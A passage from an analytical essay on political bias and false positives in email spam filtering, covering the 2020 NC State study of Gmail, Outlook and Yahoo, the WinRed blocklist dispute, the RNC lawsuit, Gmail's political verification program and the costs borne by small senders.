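*A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (Iqbal, Khan and colleagues, 2022) compares how Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo filtered campaign emails during the 2020 elections. The researchers, from North Carolina State University, opened 102 new accounts across the three services and subscribed them to emails from 236 candidates. Over five months they collected 318,108 emails. In the accounts they left untouched, Gmail marked 67.6% of Republican emails and 8.2% of Democratic ones as spam, while Outlook marked 75.4% of Republican emails and 95.8% of Democratic ones. Yahoo also marked a larger share of Democratic emails than Republican ones.

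The accounts had subscribed to all the emails, so if permission is the standard, every diverted email was a mistake, and Outlook had the most. But no real supporters were reading the mail, so the study can't show which emails people would have wanted. The accounts also had no history from which a filter could learn a user's preferences.

A gap this wide could appear even if a filter ignored politics. Suppose it diverts 90% of unwanted emails and 2% of wanted ones, whoever sends them. It would match Gmail's figures if about 75% of the Republican emails and 7% of the Democratic ones were unwanted. The results from Outlook and Yahoo make such a large difference less plausible, because those services diverted a larger share of Democratic emails than Republican ones. However, different filters may respond to different sending habits. Gmail tended to mark a larger share of each party's emails as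 spam in weeks when that party sent more.

The evidence about sending habits is better for 2025. That August, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission wrote to Google about reports that Gmail was flagging messages from WinRed, the Republican fundraising platform, but not from its Democratic counterpart, ActBlue. Two anti-spam companies, Koli-Lõks and SURBL, told Krebs on Security (2025) that WinRed's emails hit their spamtraps far more often than ActBlue's, which suggests that WinRed's senders were using harvested or purchased addresses. Using such addresses is a good reason to filter a sender's mail regardless of party, but the 2025 evidence can't explain what Gmail did in 2020.

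According to The Blaze's *Republican emails went to spam. Google denies it was political bias* (2026), researchers at the Universities of Iowa and Alabama estimated that Republican fundraisers lost $117 million in donations during two periods in 2025 when Gmail was diverting their emails. Delivery returned to normal after Google stopped using SURBL's blocklist that September.

If the study is right, the list probably caused much of the filtering, but that doesn't show whether WinRed deserved to be on it. Google disputes the study's methods, and The Blaze, a conservative outlet, accepts that the research doesn't establish political bias. Some of the gap may remain. Townhall (2026), another conservative outlet, reported in March that a group called Inbox.GOP had found 64% of Democratic emails and 46% of Republican ones reaching the inbox over 90 days.

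Regulators and courts haven't settled the factual question. Republican complaints to the Federal Election Commission failed, and in January 2026 a federal appeals court rejected the Republican National Committee's lawsuit. According to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter* (2026), the committee couldn't show a special relationship with Google, what harm it had suffered or how Google had caused that harm. The court also worried that liability would discourage useful filtering. The blog, which is scornful of the lawsuit, adds that the North Carolina researchers objected to the committee's interpretation of their study.

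These reasons would also make it hard for a small business to sue. The committee lost its discrimination claim partly because it sent mail to Gmail users but wasn't one itself, and most businesses are in the same position.

In August 2026 Google announced a verification program for political committees. Campbell (2026) reports in *Gmail verification program lets political campaigns escape its spam filter* that verified campaigns can bypass Gmail's spam filter. This should prevent most false positives for these campaigns, but verifying a committee's identity doesn't show that anyone wants its mail. Kenneth Pennington, a Democratic strategist, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that users would be "flooded with unwanted political spam".

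### Who bears the cost

Political parties can pay for lawsuits and studies, and Google eventually made special arrangements for them. A new company has none of these advantages and no record of people opening its mail.

Small senders can also suffer for other senders' behavior. Google's *Top 10 Gmail sender issues* warns that when several senders share a domain or server address, all of them can get a poor reputation. A large retailer can afford its own servers and a specialist to monitor them, while a bakery on a cheap mailing service shares its server with strangers. Some blocklists also charge for quick removal. The Swiss list UCEPROTECT charges 89 to 449 francs per server address, which matters more to the bakery than to the retailer. Gallagher reports that few major mailbox providers are thought to use that list, so paying the fee might not improve the bakery's email delivery.

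Companies that sell to other companies often face two filters, one run by the recipient's email host and another by a security company. In Validity's tests, hosts delivered 83.0% of emails to the inbox and security filters delivered 79.0%. About 79% of emails would get through both filters if the two stopped the same ones, but only about 66% would if their results were independent. Tallybrook would probably do worse than either figure, because it writes to strangers.

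Delivery also varies by country and industry. In tests, 97.2% of emails from transportation companies reached the inbox, compared with 80.1% from real estate companies. Validity suggests real estate companies get few opens and clicks because their customers go a long time between property deals. Gallagher cites a specialist who says casinos and betting sites often reach the inbox reliably because they are good at getting people to open their mail. Filters that use engagement to decide what reaches the inbox can therefore favor casinos over legitimate real estate companies.

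Germany had the highest inbox placement rate at 97.5%, and India had one of the lowest at 71.0%. Part of that gap reflects consent, because confirmed sign-ups are common in Germany. But foreign senders can also face barriers unrelated to their conduct. Chinese mailbox providers put only 57.9% of test emails in the inbox, partly because China blocks and slows international traffic, according to Validity.

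### Mail that belonged in the spam folder

Recipients may be glad to miss much of the mail that businesses complain about losing. Dynamic Business' *Why Your Business Emails Keep Landing in Spam* lists "marketing nobody asked for" among the four usual causes and advises senders never to buy a contact list, even though its author runs a company that supplies email accounts for cold outreach.

Bouncer's recovery supports this view. The company cut its mailing list by almost half, and partway through the next holiday season its sales were up 35% on the year before, compared with 5% growth a year earlier. It also changed how it sent emails, so the smaller list can't explain all of the growth. But the result suggests that many of the people it had been writing to were no longer interested, and that the filter had been partly right. Andrew Bonar, who organizes conferences on email delivery, told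 Gallagher that filters sometimes help such companies by "ringing the alarm".

This argument is much weaker for Study Hall. An open rate of about 80%, even if somewhat inflated, suggests that most subscribers wanted the newsletter, and nothing in Gallagher's account suggests it was phishing. The argument supports sending Tallybrook's emails to the spam folder if most shop owners don't want them, but it doesn't support a warning that Tallybrook is trying to steal Dana's password.

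### Beside the losses from fraud

Business email compromise caused $2.77 billion in losses in 2024, according to FBI figures quoted in *The Complete Email Deliverability Guide*. The FBI also received 193,407 complaints about phishing and spoofing that year. Mailtrap's $60 billion figure is more than 20 times the loss from business email compromise, which makes fraud look like the smaller problem. A business lobby could use that comparison to argue for weaker filters.

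The comparison is misleading, partly because the $60 billion is unreliable. The FBI's $2.77 billion covers only one kind of fraud, and only the losses that victims report. Criminals also took that money while filters were blocking much of their mail, and would presumably have taken more without the filters.

A provider deciding whether to make its filter stricter needs to know how much more fraud the change would stop and how many more honest emails it would divert. The totals for fraud and for diverted honest email don't show this. The provider could learn more by running the stricter filter on a random sample of mail without acting on the results. Investigators could then check the newly flagged emails for fraud, and the provider could ask recipients which of the honest ones they wanted.
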